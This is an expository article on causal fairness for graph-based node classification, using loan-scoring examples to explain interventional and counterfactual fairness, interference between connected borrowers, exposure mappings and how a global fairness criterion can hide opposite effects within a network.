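# Causal fairness in node classification when sensitive attributes affect connected people

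## Node classifiers, fairness measures and causal models

Node classification predicts a label for each member, or node, of a network from the nodes' features and the ties between them. For example, a lender may predict which borrowers will repay from the incomes and payment records of each borrower and that borrower's contacts. Causal fairness concerns whether a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, changes the predictions through some chain of cause and effect. Researchers developed the standard definitions for people whose data are unrelated, but the data of borrowers in a network are often related.

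Fortune (2015) reported on a patent that Facebook had recently obtained, which describes a lender who averages the credit ratings of an applicant's social contacts and rejects the application if the average falls below a minimum. EU law now restricts this. According to the European Parliament's summary of the consumer credit directive, social networks do not count as an external source for checking whether a consumer can repay. Pitsilloudis (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency that the EU's new consumer credit rules took effect on 20 November 2026.

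Recent credit models draw on commercial ties instead. *Credit Risk Analysis for SMEs Using Graph Neural Networks in Supply Chain* (2025) treats loan default among small firms as a yes-or-no label on each node of a supply chain. *DefaultGNN* (2026) reports a trial with a licensed rating agency, which added default scores from a network of buyers and sellers to its existing credit scores. In a simulation of loan approvals, the share of sole proprietors who qualified rose from 36.13% to 47.24%, while the default rate among them fell from 0.14% to 0.11%. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026), however, found that graph models alone improved little on a strong conventional model, and that combining the two worked best. It used a graph of over 31 million nodes that links borrowers to their payments and card histories.

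### How a graph neural network scores a borrower

Take a lender that knows each borrower's income, a sensitive attribute $s$ coded 0 or 1, and who is in contact with whom. A common tool for its task is a graph neural network, which works by message passing. In one round, the model computes a new representation of each node from the node's own representation and an aggregate of its neighbours':

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \,\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\Big)$$

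Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers that represents node $i$ (at the start, its features), $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights that the model learns from borrowers whose outcome the lender knows, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The aggregate in this version is an average; other versions use sums or weighted averages. A second round adds information from contacts of contacts, since the neighbours' representations already contain their own neighbours' features. A last step turns the final representation into a score.

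Mixing a borrower's features with those of their contacts can make two borrowers with identical records look different to the lender. Suppose income in thousands is the only feature, the weights are 0.6 for the borrower's own income and 0.4 for the contacts' average, and $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged. A borrower who earns 40 and has two contacts earning 20 and 30 gets the value 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 = 34. Another borrower who also earns 40, but whose contacts earn 60 and 70, gets 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 65 = 50.

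If people mostly know others in their own group, mixing information between neighbors can make the groups' representations diverge. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy network whose node features start out evenly spread. When most ties run within groups, the groups receive different information and end up with different representations.

### Gaps in the observed predictions

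The simplest fairness measures compare the predictions that the two groups actually receive. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the lender predicts repayment and approves the loan, and $Y=1$ when the borrower really does repay. Let $p_s$ be the share of applicants in group $s$ whom the lender approves. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates:

$$\Delta_{DP} = |p_1 - p_0|$$

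Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who deserve the favourable prediction. If $q_s$ is the approval rate among those members of group $s$ who really do repay, the gap is

$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_1 - q_0|.$$

Dong and colleagues define both gaps for node classification, where each rate is a probability for a node drawn at random from the network.

One of the two gaps can be zero when the other is not. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. With $s=1$, 80 would repay, and the lender approves 72 of them and 3 of the 20 who would not. With $s=0$, 50 would repay, and the lender approves 45 of them and 5 of the 50 who would not. In both groups the lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. The overall approval rates are 75% and 50%, so the demographic parity gap is 25 percentage points.

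Which gap matters depends on why fewer people in one group repay, and neither formula includes the reason. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a loan case. A prejudiced employer turns away a qualified applicant, who then has no job and defaults on a loan. A lender who predicts the default is accurate and can satisfy equal opportunity, even though the borrower's group membership caused the default through the employer's prejudice. To account for this in the definition of fairness, the lender needs a causal model.

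### Observing an attribute and setting it

A structural causal model consists of background variables, which the model leaves unexplained, and one equation for each remaining variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and the background. For now the lender can leave the contacts aside and score each borrower on income alone. Let the attribute affect income (in thousands), and income affect the score (the predicted chance of repayment):

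$$\text{income} = 30 + 10s + u, \qquad \text{score} = 0.20 + 0.01 \times \text{income}$$

The background term $u$ is +5 or −5 with equal probability, and half of the borrowers have $s=1$.

An intervention, written do(·), replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. If a lender observes that a borrower earns 45, it can infer from this effect that its cause is $s=1$, because no one with $s=0$ earns more than 35. But if someone sets every borrower's income to 45, half of them still have $s=1$, because an intervention on income changes only variables downstream of income.

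For the sensitive attribute the relevant quantity is the total effect,

$$E[Y \mid do(s=1)] - E[Y \mid do(s=0)],$$

with the score in place of $Y$ when the concern is the classifier. In the model above, setting $s$ to 1 raises average income from 30 to 40 and the average score from 0.50 to 0.60, a total effect of 0.10. Observation gives the same figure here, since nothing in the model affects $s$. Note too that the lender never uses $s$ as an input. Leaving the attribute out of the formula does not remove its effect.

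The observed difference in average scores and the total effect are no longer equal once $s$ and income have a common cause. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) treats birthplace as such a cause in a model of race and criminal-risk scores, and it can be one in the lender example too. Suppose half of the borrowers come from an eastern town and half from a western one. In the east 80% have $s=1$, in the west 20%, and coming from the east adds 20 to income regardless of $s$. Average income is now 56 among borrowers with $s=1$ and 34 among those with $s=0$, so the observed difference in average scores is 0.22. The total effect is still 0.10, and the other 0.12 is due to birthplace.

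If an eastern origin lowers income by 20 instead, the averages are 24 and 26. Borrowers with $s=1$ then score 0.02 lower on average, even though $s=1$ still raises each person's score by 0.10. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review of clinical algorithms, warns that an observed gap can point the opposite way from the causal one, as it does here.

In either version, the lender can recover the total effect by comparing borrowers within each town and then averaging over the towns, if the town is the only common cause. How often such common causes exist is debatable. Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to have no common cause with the outcome. If that holds for the lender's borrowers, and the borrowers are independent of one another, the observed difference in average scores equals the total effect.

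### Interventional and counterfactual fairness

Interventional fairness turns the idea of a total effect into a requirement. In its plain form, the predictions must have the same distribution whichever value the attribute is set to:

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(s=1)) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(s=0)) \quad \text{for every } y$$

For a yes-or-no prediction, having the same distribution under both interventions is equivalent to having the same average. For a score, requiring equal distributions is stricter than requiring equal averages. For example, a classifier could give everyone 0.5 under one intervention, and give half the people 0 and half 1 under the other. The averages would be equal, but the distributions would be very different. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the weaker requirement of equal averages when they extend the idea to networks in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph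 Data*.

A broader version of the definition, due to Salimi and colleagues, allows for admissible features, which the decision-maker may legitimately use. It requires predictions to agree across values of the sensitive attribute when an intervention sets that attribute and holds the admissible features fixed. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) gives the example of hiring for physically demanding work, where scores on a physical test are admissible. The choice of admissible features can determine whether a model passes. The attribute affects the lender's score only through income, so the score passes if income is admissible and fails by 0.10 if it is not.

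Counterfactual fairness is a requirement about individuals. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with observed features $x$ and attribute $s$, and for any other value $s'$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{s}(U)=y \mid x, s) = P(\hat{Y}_{s'}(U)=y \mid x, s) \quad \text{for every } y,$$

where $\hat{Y}_{s'}(U)$ is the prediction that results from setting the attribute to $s'$ while the person's background variables $U$ stay the same. The calculation has three steps. Take a borrower with $s=0$ who comes from the eastern town, in the version where that adds 20, and who earns 55.

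1. Abduction: infer the background from the evidence. Since 55 = 30 + 20 + $u$, this borrower has $u=5$.
2. Action: replace the equation for the attribute with $s=1$.
3. Prediction: run the model forward again. Income becomes 65, and the score goes from 0.75 to 0.85.

The score changed, so the classifier is not counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. The lender could therefore score borrowers on $u$, the part of income that $s$ does not affect, but it must know $s$ to obtain $u$. Using the sensitive attribute can thus make a predictor fair, as they show with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers and members of one race both prefer red cars, but members of that race are no more aggressive than anyone else. Pricing by car colour alone overcharges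 that race. In a linear model, regressing on both colour and race corrects for this and is counterfactually fair.

Counterfactual fairness implies the plain form of interventional fairness, since an equality that holds for every borrower also holds for borrowers as a group. The converse does not hold. If half of the borrowers would score 0.6 with $s=1$ and 0.5 with $s=0$, and the other half would score the reverse, the distribution of scores is the same under both interventions, but every borrower's score depends on $s$.

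Checking the individual requirement also takes more knowledge. Chikahara points out that partial knowledge of the causal graph, the diagram of which variables affect which, can be enough to compute interventional distributions, whereas the three steps above used the equations. Even the graph is hard to determine. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible graphs on ten variables at about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ and shows that the result of a fairness audit can change with the graph the auditor picks.

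### The assumption of no interference

Everything so far treats the borrowers one at a time. The assumption behind this is that one person's attribute does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call it no interference, and it forms part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) traces to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s and 1980s. In principle, borrower $i$'s score could depend on the attributes of all $N$ borrowers, which gives it the form $\hat{Y}_i(s_1, \dots, s_N)$. No interference means, in the notation of *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) adapted to the lender, that

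$$\hat{Y}_i(s_1, \dots, s_i, \dots, s_N) = \hat{Y}_i(s_i).$$

The phrase "set the attribute to 1" has two readings when there are many borrowers. The lender could consider changing one borrower's attribute, leave everyone else's as it is, record the change in that borrower's score, and average such changes over all borrowers:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[\hat{Y}_i(1, s_{-i}) - \hat{Y}_i(0, s_{-i})\big]$$

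Here $s_{-i}$ stands for the attributes of everybody except $i$. Or it could consider changing everyone's attribute together:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[\hat{Y}_i(1, \dots, 1) - \hat{Y}_i(0, \dots, 0)\big]$$

Without interference the other people's attributes drop out of both expressions, and each becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[\hat{Y}_i(1) - \hat{Y}_i(0)\big].$$

With the income equation above, both equal 0.10, so an author who writes do($s=1$) doesn't need to specify whose attribute the intervention sets.

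Work on causal fairness still relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), under which one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists SUTVA, rather loosely worded, as the first of its three assumptions and treats the model's outputs as independent samples. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) states it more carefully for the effect of race on decisions. Each unit is a decision-maker paired with one decision, and its outcome depends only on its own configuration. Some fairness research does allow for interference, though *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) describes it as limited. An early example, *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), lets a policy applied to one person affect others, but in its notation the only protected attribute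 that each person's outcome depends on is their own.

The assumption is false in some familiar cases. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of infection, where a person's risk depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. *Your Neighbor Matters* (2024) argues that on peer-to-peer loan platforms, one person's sensitive attribute can affect decisions about others. The lender has particular reason to doubt the assumption, because its classifier scores borrowers partly on their contacts' incomes.

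The lender also can't count on the error being small. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) derives the difference between what the standard formula for independent samples gives and the average effect of a unit's own treatment. This bias depends on how strongly people respond to the treatment of others, and on how well a person's own treatment predicts the treatment of those others. When friends tend to share a race, a borrower's race is a strong predictor of their friends' race. If one borrower's attribute also changes other borrowers' scores, a definition of fairness has to specify whose attribute the intervention sets and which of the resulting effects must be zero.

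## How one person's attribute reaches another person's prediction

A contact's race can change a borrower's score by changing the borrower's own finances, by changing the contact's finances when the lender's formula uses them, or by influencing who becomes the borrower's contact. The score can also correlate with the contact's race without either person affecting the other. A lender that wants to remove the dependence needs a different remedy in each case.

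### Spillover, aggregation, ties and homophily

A contact's sensitive attribute can spill over into the borrower's own features. If two people own a shop and some customers stay away because of one partner's race, the other partner's income falls too, and the lender sees the lower income in her record. The contact's attribute $s_j$ has then affected $x_i$, the features of borrower $i$. Sometimes the effect passes through the contact's finances. For example, an employer turns a man away because of his race, he can no longer pay his share of the rent, and his sister's savings shrink. In the terms of *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014), the shop is a case of direct interference and the rent is a case of contagion, where one person's outcome affects another's.

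Aggregation by the classifier can also carry a contact's attribute into the borrower's score without changing the borrower's own features. The attribute changes the contact's features, which the classifier then combines with the borrower's. In the earlier example, a graph neural network gave a weight of 0.6 to the borrower's own income and 0.4 to the average income of two contacts. If one contact's attribute raises that contact's income by 10, the average rises by 5 and the borrower's value by 2. If the lender also includes $s$ itself as a feature, the contacts' attributes enter the average directly, even if they don't affect anyone's income.

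So there can be interference in scores without interference in incomes. Ogburn and VanderWeele make a similar point about a household in which one member gets cooking classes and coupons for fresh produce. The other member's benefit is direct interference if the outcome is cholesterol, because one person's cholesterol level does not change another's, but it is contagion if the outcome is diet.

Attributes can also affect who is connected to whom. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, point out that race can influence a person's social relations and the neighbourhood they live in. Suppose a business club rejects an applicant because of their race. The applicant earns 40 and has two contacts, who earn 20 and 30. As a member, the applicant would instead have had two contacts who earn 60 and 70. With the weights above, the applicant's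 value is 34 instead of 50. The rejection also changes the members' values, because the applicant's income is left out of their averages. This is closest to what Ogburn and VanderWeele call allocational interference, in which the treatment assigns people to groups, such as children to classrooms, and so changes the network.

Homophily is the tendency of connected people to resemble each other, and it can arise without anyone's attribute affecting anyone else. In the earlier example of two towns of equal size, 80% of eastern borrowers and 20% of western borrowers have $s=1$. Suppose people know only others from their own town, a borrower's contacts have the same mix of attributes as the town, and the town itself has no effect on income. Under the earlier equations, the average score is 0.58 in the east and 0.52 in the west. Borrowers whose contacts mostly have $s=1$ therefore score 0.06 higher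 on average, but setting the attributes of a borrower's contacts to 0 would not change that borrower's score.

The homophily gap $r$ measures how strongly contacts share the attribute. It is the average fraction of a node's neighbours that have $s=1$, taken over nodes with $s=1$, minus the same average over nodes with $s=0$. In the two towns, $r = 0.68 - 0.32 = 0.36$.

Researchers sometimes build a network by linking people who are similar. Dai and colleagues use one dataset that links credit-card users with similar payment information and another that links bank clients with similar credit accounts. Linked people may not know each other, so one person's sex, the sensitive attribute in both datasets, has no obvious way to affect another's finances. But if sex affects how people pay, it also affects who is linked to whom.

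Now suppose the lender gives up the graph neural network and scores each borrower on that borrower's own features alone. This removes some of the effects and not others:

| What relates the contact's attribute to the borrower's score | Effect if the classifier also reads contacts' features | Effect if it reads only the borrower's features |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover into the borrower's features | Yes | Yes |
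| A change in the contact's features only | Yes | No |
| A change in who is connected | Yes, if the contacts' features differ as a result | Only if contacts affect the borrower's features |
| Homophily alone | No, only a correlation | No, only a correlation |

Exclusion from the business club can still affect the prediction of a lender that ignores contacts, depending on what members do for each other. Exclusion has no effect if members only socialise, but if they pass each other work, it lowers the applicant's own income, which remains in the record. Homophily is a separate problem because it confounds estimates of real spillover.

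Dai and colleagues define fair node classification using a classifier that maps a node's own features to a label. Under that definition, a contact's attribute can affect the node's prediction only through spillover into the node's features. Their experiments also include graph convolutional networks, a common type of graph neural network, where aggregation of neighbors' information can add to the effect.

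### A causal model for the whole network

Once people affect each other, a causal diagram has to depict a whole group instead of one typical person, as Ogburn and VanderWeele explain. One of the datasets above has 30,000 credit-card users. With an attribute, a feature and a decision for each of them, the full diagram would have 90,000 variables. The network structural causal model of Dai and colleagues stays small because it stores the ties and the causal relations separately. It has four parts:

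1. A network $\mathcal{G}$, whose nodes are people and whose ties mark where interference is possible.
2. Exogenous variables $\mathbf{U}$, the background variables, with separate values for each node.
3. Endogenous variables $\mathbf{V}$, such as the attribute, income and the decision, also with values for each node.
4. Structural equations $\mathbf{F}$, which determine each endogenous variable.

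For a variable $X$ and a node $i$, the structural equation has the form

$$x^{(i)} = f\big(\mathrm{pa}_X^{(i)},\ \{\mathrm{pa}_X^{(j)} : j \in \mathrm{ne}^{1:k}(i)\},\ u_X^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_X^{(i)}$ denotes the values of $X$'s direct causes for node $i$, and $\mathrm{ne}^{1:k}(i)$ is the set of nodes within $k$ hops of $i$. Suppose $X$ is income and its only direct cause is the sensitive attribute. With $k=1$, a borrower's income depends on the borrower's own attribute, the attributes of direct contacts, and the borrower's background term. With $k=2$, it also depends on the attributes of contacts' contacts. If no equation used the neighbours' values, this would be an ordinary structural causal model that applies to each person separately.

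In a networked causal diagram, each variable appears once, and there are two kinds of arrow. A single-line arrow means that one variable affects another only within the same person. A double-line arrow means that the effect also reaches other people in the network. In the shop example, a double-line arrow runs from the attribute to income, and a single-line arrow runs from income to the lender's decision. Dai and colleagues assume the same pattern for node classification, with interference only from the sensitive attribute to the features, although they state that their methods can handle interference between any pair of variables.

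All nodes share the function $f$, but it takes fewer inputs for a borrower with two contacts than for one with forty, so in practice the two borrowers' incomes follow different mechanisms. Dai and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to computing interventions, because the standard rules assume one mechanism for everybody.

Interventions in this model don't change the ties, so it leaves out the business club, where a person of a different race would have had different contacts. The causal model of Ma and colleagues includes such cases, with arrows from a person's attribute to that person's features and ties, and from a contact's attribute to the person's label. The drawback is that their method must also predict how an intervention would change the ties.

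The equation also fits contagion within a single variable poorly. Suppose a contact's income affects the borrower's income. Income is not one of its own direct causes, so the equation for the borrower's income has no term for the contact's income. It can still include the part of the effect that comes from the contact's attribute, but not the part that comes from the contact's good or bad luck, which is in the contact's background term. One remedy is to treat income at successive dates as separate variables. Ogburn and VanderWeele also draw contagion over time, because two people's outcomes at the same moment cannot cause each other.

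### Neighbourhood interference and exposure mappings

Without further assumptions, a borrower's score could differ for every combination of attributes in the network. For $N$ borrowers there are $2^N$ combinations, which is more than a billion when $N$ is 30.

Statisticians first worked on this problem in studies of infectious disease. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* credits a 2008 paper by Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran with the first causal definitions of spillover effects for two-stage randomised trials, which randomise groups first and then individuals within them. Hudgens and Halloran assumed partial interference, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes as interference within groups but not between them. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* explains that even under this assumption, a group of $N$ people has $2^N$ possible vaccine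 allocations, and each person has a potential outcome for every one.

Partial interference would suit a lender whose borrowers live in separate villages and know nobody outside their own. Social networks often have few such separate blocks, or none. Neighbourhood interference instead draws a boundary around each person. With direct contacts only, it means that

$$\hat{Y}_i(s_1, \dots, s_N) = \hat{Y}_i(s_i, s_{N(i)}),$$

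where $s_{N(i)}$ lists the attributes of $i$'s contacts. The network structural causal model sets a boundary of $k$ hops. Ma and colleagues choose theirs differently: they rank the other nodes by their importance to $i$ and keep a fixed number at the top of the ranking.

A borrower with ten contacts still has $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible scores. An exposure mapping reduces the number further by summarising the contacts' attributes. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, define it as a function $g(\mathbf{s}, \theta_i)$ of the full assignment $\mathbf{s}$ and the traits $\theta_i$ of unit $i$, such as its list of ties. The mapping is properly specified if, for any two assignments $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{s}'$,

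$$g(\mathbf{s}, \theta_i) = g(\mathbf{s}', \theta_i) \ \Rightarrow\ \hat{Y}_i(\mathbf{s}) = \hat{Y}_i(\mathbf{s}').$$

In words, if two assignments give a person the same exposure, they must give that person the same outcome. If a borrower's exposure consists of their own attribute and the share of their contacts with $s=1$, a borrower with ten contacts has only 2 × 11 = 22 possible scores.

The usual assumption of no interference is the special case in which a person's exposure consists only of their own attribute. At the other extreme, every assignment gives every person a unique exposure. Aronow and Samii note that an experiment could not then meaningfully estimate the average effect of an exposure, so the analyst has to judge how far interference extends. In their application to an anti-conflict programme in middle schools, students could encounter the programme by taking part or through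 friends who took part. Analysts now usually also assume a locality condition, under which a person's exposure depends only on assignments and ties in their neighbourhood. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) calls this condition standard for average effects.

The choice of summary also matters, because people with equal counts can have different shares. If one borrower has 2 contacts and another has 20, and each has 2 contacts with $s=1$, their counts are equal but their shares are 1 and 0.1. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) uses counts in a linear model, where exposure is a person's own treatment together with the number of treated neighbours in each of several sets.

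Both summaries treat all contacts in a set alike. Suppose a borrower has two contacts, a spouse and a colleague, and the spouse's attribute has the larger effect. If only one of them has $s=1$, the share is one half whichever one it is, but the borrower's score differs, so the mapping is not properly specified. *Treatment Effect Estimation with Differentiated Networked Effect on Graph Data* (Lin, Bao and Kashima, 2026) models such differences between neighbours explicitly. Its methods estimated individual effects better than existing methods on three real-world networks, which suggests that a simple share can lose important information.

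Exposure mappings also do not specify how a peer's treatment has its effect. Aronow and Samii call their description "reduced form" because it does not separate the direct effect of a peer's treatment from its effect through the peer's outcome. An accurate mapping can therefore show how much the contacts' attributes matter without showing whether the lender's formula is responsible.

A variable listed as a person's own attribute can also be a summary of their neighbours. Suppose a peer-to-peer lending platform lists a "location" for each borrower, which is a score it computes from the risk of the borrower's neighbours. This score is closer to an exposure than to an attribute like race. Changing it corresponds to giving the borrower neighbours with a different level of risk, not to moving the borrower to another town. Borrowers who share neighbours will also tend to have similar scores because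 of how the platform computes them, so similar scores are not evidence that one borrower affects another.

### Two ways to produce the same scores

Take a lender whose expected scores follow a simple exposure mapping:

$$E[\text{score}_i] = 0.3 + 0.1\,s_i + 0.3\,m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of borrower $i$'s contacts with $s=1$, and every borrower has at least one contact. A borrower with $s=0$ and four contacts, one of whom has $s=1$, has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.375. Setting a second contact's attribute to 1 raises the expected score to 0.45. Changing the attribute of one of $d$ contacts from 0 to 1 adds $0.3/d$, so for a borrower with three contacts, each contact's attribute affects the expected score as much as the borrower's own.

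Spillover into features can produce this equation. Let the contacts' attributes affect the borrower's income, and let the lender look only at that income:

$$\text{income}_i = 10 + 10s_i + 30m_i + u_i, \qquad \text{score}_i = 0.20 + 0.01 \times \text{income}_i$$

The background term $u_i$ averages zero, so the expected score is 0.20 + 0.10 + $0.1s_i$ + $0.3m_i$, as required.

Aggregation can produce it too. Let income depend only on a borrower's own attribute, as in the original income equation, and let the lender add the average income of the borrower's contacts, $\bar{c}_i$, to the formula:

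$$\text{income}_i = 30 + 10s_i + u_i, \qquad \text{score}_i = -0.90 + 0.01 \times \text{income}_i + 0.03 \times \bar{c}_i$$

The contacts' expected average income is $30 + 10m_i$. The expected score is then $-0.90 + 0.30 + 0.1s_i + 0.90 + 0.3m_i$, which again equals $0.3 + 0.1s_i + 0.3m_i$.

The two lenders have the same expected scores for every combination of attributes, but they need different remedies. The lender that aggregates can remove the contacts' influence by dropping $\bar{c}_i$ from its formula. The other lender never used the contacts, so it would have to subtract $30m_i$ from each borrower's income, which requires knowing the contacts' sensitive attributes.

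## Equal average outputs when everyone's attribute is set

Global interventional fairness depends only on a classifier's expected outputs, so it gives the same verdict on both lenders. In the form that Dai and colleagues use, a classifier $h$ is causally fair if

$$E[h(x) \mid do(s^+)] = E[h(x) \mid do(s^-)],$$

where $x$ stands for a node's features, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two values of the attribute, here 1 and 0. The intervention sets the attribute of every node in every neighbourhood. The left side minus the right side is the total effect of changing everyone's attribute together, so the condition requires that effect to be zero.

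The intervention can change borrowers' features, but not their ties or background terms. The lender also does not refit the trained classifier's weights to the hypothetical borrowers. The condition averages outputs over all nodes, so it places no requirement on any particular borrower's output.

In the running example, the expected score is $0.3 + 0.1s_i + 0.3m_i$, where $m_i$ is the share of contacts with $s=1$. The expected score is 0.7 if everyone has $s=1$, since every $m_i$ is then 1, and 0.3 if everyone has $s=0$. The total effect is 0.4, so both lenders fail this criterion.

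Changing one borrower's attribute alone raises that borrower's expected score by 0.1. An auditor who edits one application at a time would therefore find only a quarter of the total effect. The rest appears in the scores of the borrower's contacts. Each contact's score rises by 0.3 divided by that contact's own number of contacts, and these increases add up to 0.3 per edited borrower on average.

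The total effect of 0.4 does not depend on who has $s=1$ now, or on how strongly contacts share the attribute, because the intervention overwrites the existing pattern. A borrower's score here depends only on the attributes of the borrower and the borrower's contacts, so the auditor does not need to imagine the whole network changing at once. The auditor can set just those attributes, record the borrower's score, and repeat this for every borrower to get the same average.

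### Other comparisons on the same network

Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, point out that there is no universal definition of a causal effect when people affect each other. Statisticians call the comparison of everyone treated with no one treated the global average treatment effect or the total treatment effect. It is useful to a government or company deciding whether to treat everybody. That reason does not apply to race or sex because, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) remarks, nobody intends to literally set a protected attribute. The argument for using it in fairness is that it includes the effects of other people's attributes as well as a person's own.

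*COPF* (2026), a framework for fairness in networks that change over time, allows for local interference but targets the effect of a unit's own exposure, not the effect of intervening on everyone jointly. Bhadra and Schweinberger also describe comparisons between two assignments that each treat only some people.

The definition compares only two networks, one where everyone has $s=1$ and one where everyone has $s=0$. It can therefore miss effects that occur in real networks, which contain both groups. Partial assignments can reveal these effects. Suppose a lender's expected score is $0.6 - 0.8\,m_i(1-m_i)$. The score is 0.6 when all of a borrower's contacts have the same attribute and falls to 0.4 when they are evenly mixed. The lender passes because the score is 0.6 in both of the compared networks, even though the lender penalises people for having contacts in both groups.

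### The total effect of an aggregating classifier

Let each borrower's feature depend on the borrower's own attribute with strength $\alpha$ and on the contacts' attributes with strength $\beta$:

$$x_i = \alpha s_i + \beta m_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The lender gives weight $w_0$ to the borrower's own feature and $w_1$ to the average feature of the borrower's $d_i$ contacts:

$$\text{score}_i = w_0 x_i + w_1 \,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j$$

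Any constants in these equations would cancel, and every borrower has at least one contact. When everyone has $s=1$, every feature equals $\alpha + \beta$ plus its noise term, and so does the average over contacts, with the average of their noise. The score is then

$$(w_0 + w_1)(\alpha + \beta) + w_0\varepsilon_i + w_1\bar{\varepsilon}_i,$$

where $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ is the contacts' average noise. When everyone has $s=0$, only the two noise terms remain. They are the same as before, because the intervention leaves the background alone. The total effect is

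$$(w_0 + w_1)(\alpha + \beta).$$

In this model, every borrower's score changes by exactly this amount, so averaging conceals no differences between borrowers. The formula also reproduces the running example. The lender that uses only the borrower's income has $w_0 = 0.01$, $w_1 = 0$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 30$, which gives 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. The lender that aggregates has $w_0 = 0.01$, $w_1 = 0.03$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0$, which gives 0.04 × 10 = 0.4.

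Multiplying out gives four terms, one for each route to the score:

- $w_0\alpha$: the borrower's attribute affects the borrower's feature.
- $w_0\beta$: the contacts' attributes spill over into the borrower's feature.
- $w_1\alpha$: the contacts' attributes affect their own features, which the classifier aggregates.
- $w_1\beta$: the contacts' features absorb spillover from their own contacts, one of whom is the borrower.

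The last route reaches people two steps away, even though spillover itself goes only one step.

The total effect depends only on the sum of the weights. A lender that puts 0.01 on own income has the same total effect as one that puts 0.006 on own income and 0.004 on the contacts' average. Ignoring contacts therefore lowers the total effect only if the lender doesn't move the contacts' weight to the borrower's own income. If the lender that aggregates drops the contacts' term and leaves the weight on own income unchanged, its total effect falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

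A second round of averaging with the same weights multiplies the effect by $w_0 + w_1$ again. With the weights 0.6 and 0.4 from the earlier example, the sum is 1, so extra rounds do not change the effect. The exact formula requires a linear classifier, so it does not hold for graph neural networks with nonlinear steps.

The total effect is zero if $w_1 = -w_0$ or $\beta = -\alpha$. The first condition holds, for example, if a lender scores borrowers on the difference between their income and their contacts' average income. Own and peer effects then cancel, but a borrower whose attribute changed alone would still get a different score.

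If the classifier adds up the contacts' features instead of averaging them, borrower $i$'s score changes by $(w_0 + w_1 d_i)(\alpha + \beta)$. The change now depends on the number of contacts, so it can be positive for some borrowers and negative for others.

### One borrower gains what three others lose

Take a star network of four borrowers, in which a hub knows three leaves and the leaves know only the hub. Everyone earns 40 with $s=0$ and 30 with $s=1$. The lender rewards a borrower's own income and deducts points for the contacts' combined income:

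$$\text{score}_i = 0.5 + 0.03\,(\text{income}_i - 30) - 0.02 \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\text{income}_j - 30)$$

If everyone has $s=0$, the hub scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2 and each leaf scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. If everyone has $s=1$, all four score 0.5. The hub's score rises by 0.3 and each leaf's falls by 0.1, but the average is 0.5 both times, so the classifier passes.

This verdict seems wrong, because the attribute changes every borrower's chance of a loan and three of the four are worse off with $s=1$. Opposite effects can also cancel without a network. In an example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a company disfavours women among younger applicants and disfavours men to the same degree among older ones. In the star, however, the opposite effects depend on people's positions in the network, which an auditor who compares borrowers by age or income would not see.

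*Causal Fairness Analysis* calls one fairness measure more powerful than another if a zero on the first guarantees a zero on the second. Requiring equal expected outputs for each node is more powerful in this sense than requiring equal averages among nodes with the same number of contacts, which is more powerful than the global definition. Either of the two stricter requirements would detect the unfairness in the star example.

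Per-node equality can be very restrictive, depending on the form of the classifier. In the star, the sum $w_0 + w_1 d$ must be zero for both $d=3$ and $d=1$, which is possible only if both weights are zero. A lender that adds up contacts' incomes would therefore have to stop using income altogether. If it averages them instead, every borrower's score shifts by the same amount, and per-node equality is no more restrictive than global equality.

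The cost rises further if the lender wants no one's yes-or-no decision to depend on the attribute. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, study this requirement for independent individuals. They warn that removing the average effect can leave large positive effects for some people and large negative ones for others. Averaging the absolute effects would avoid the cancellation, but it requires the joint distribution of a person's two decisions, and nobody observes both. They therefore limit the probability that the two decisions differ by means of an upper bound:

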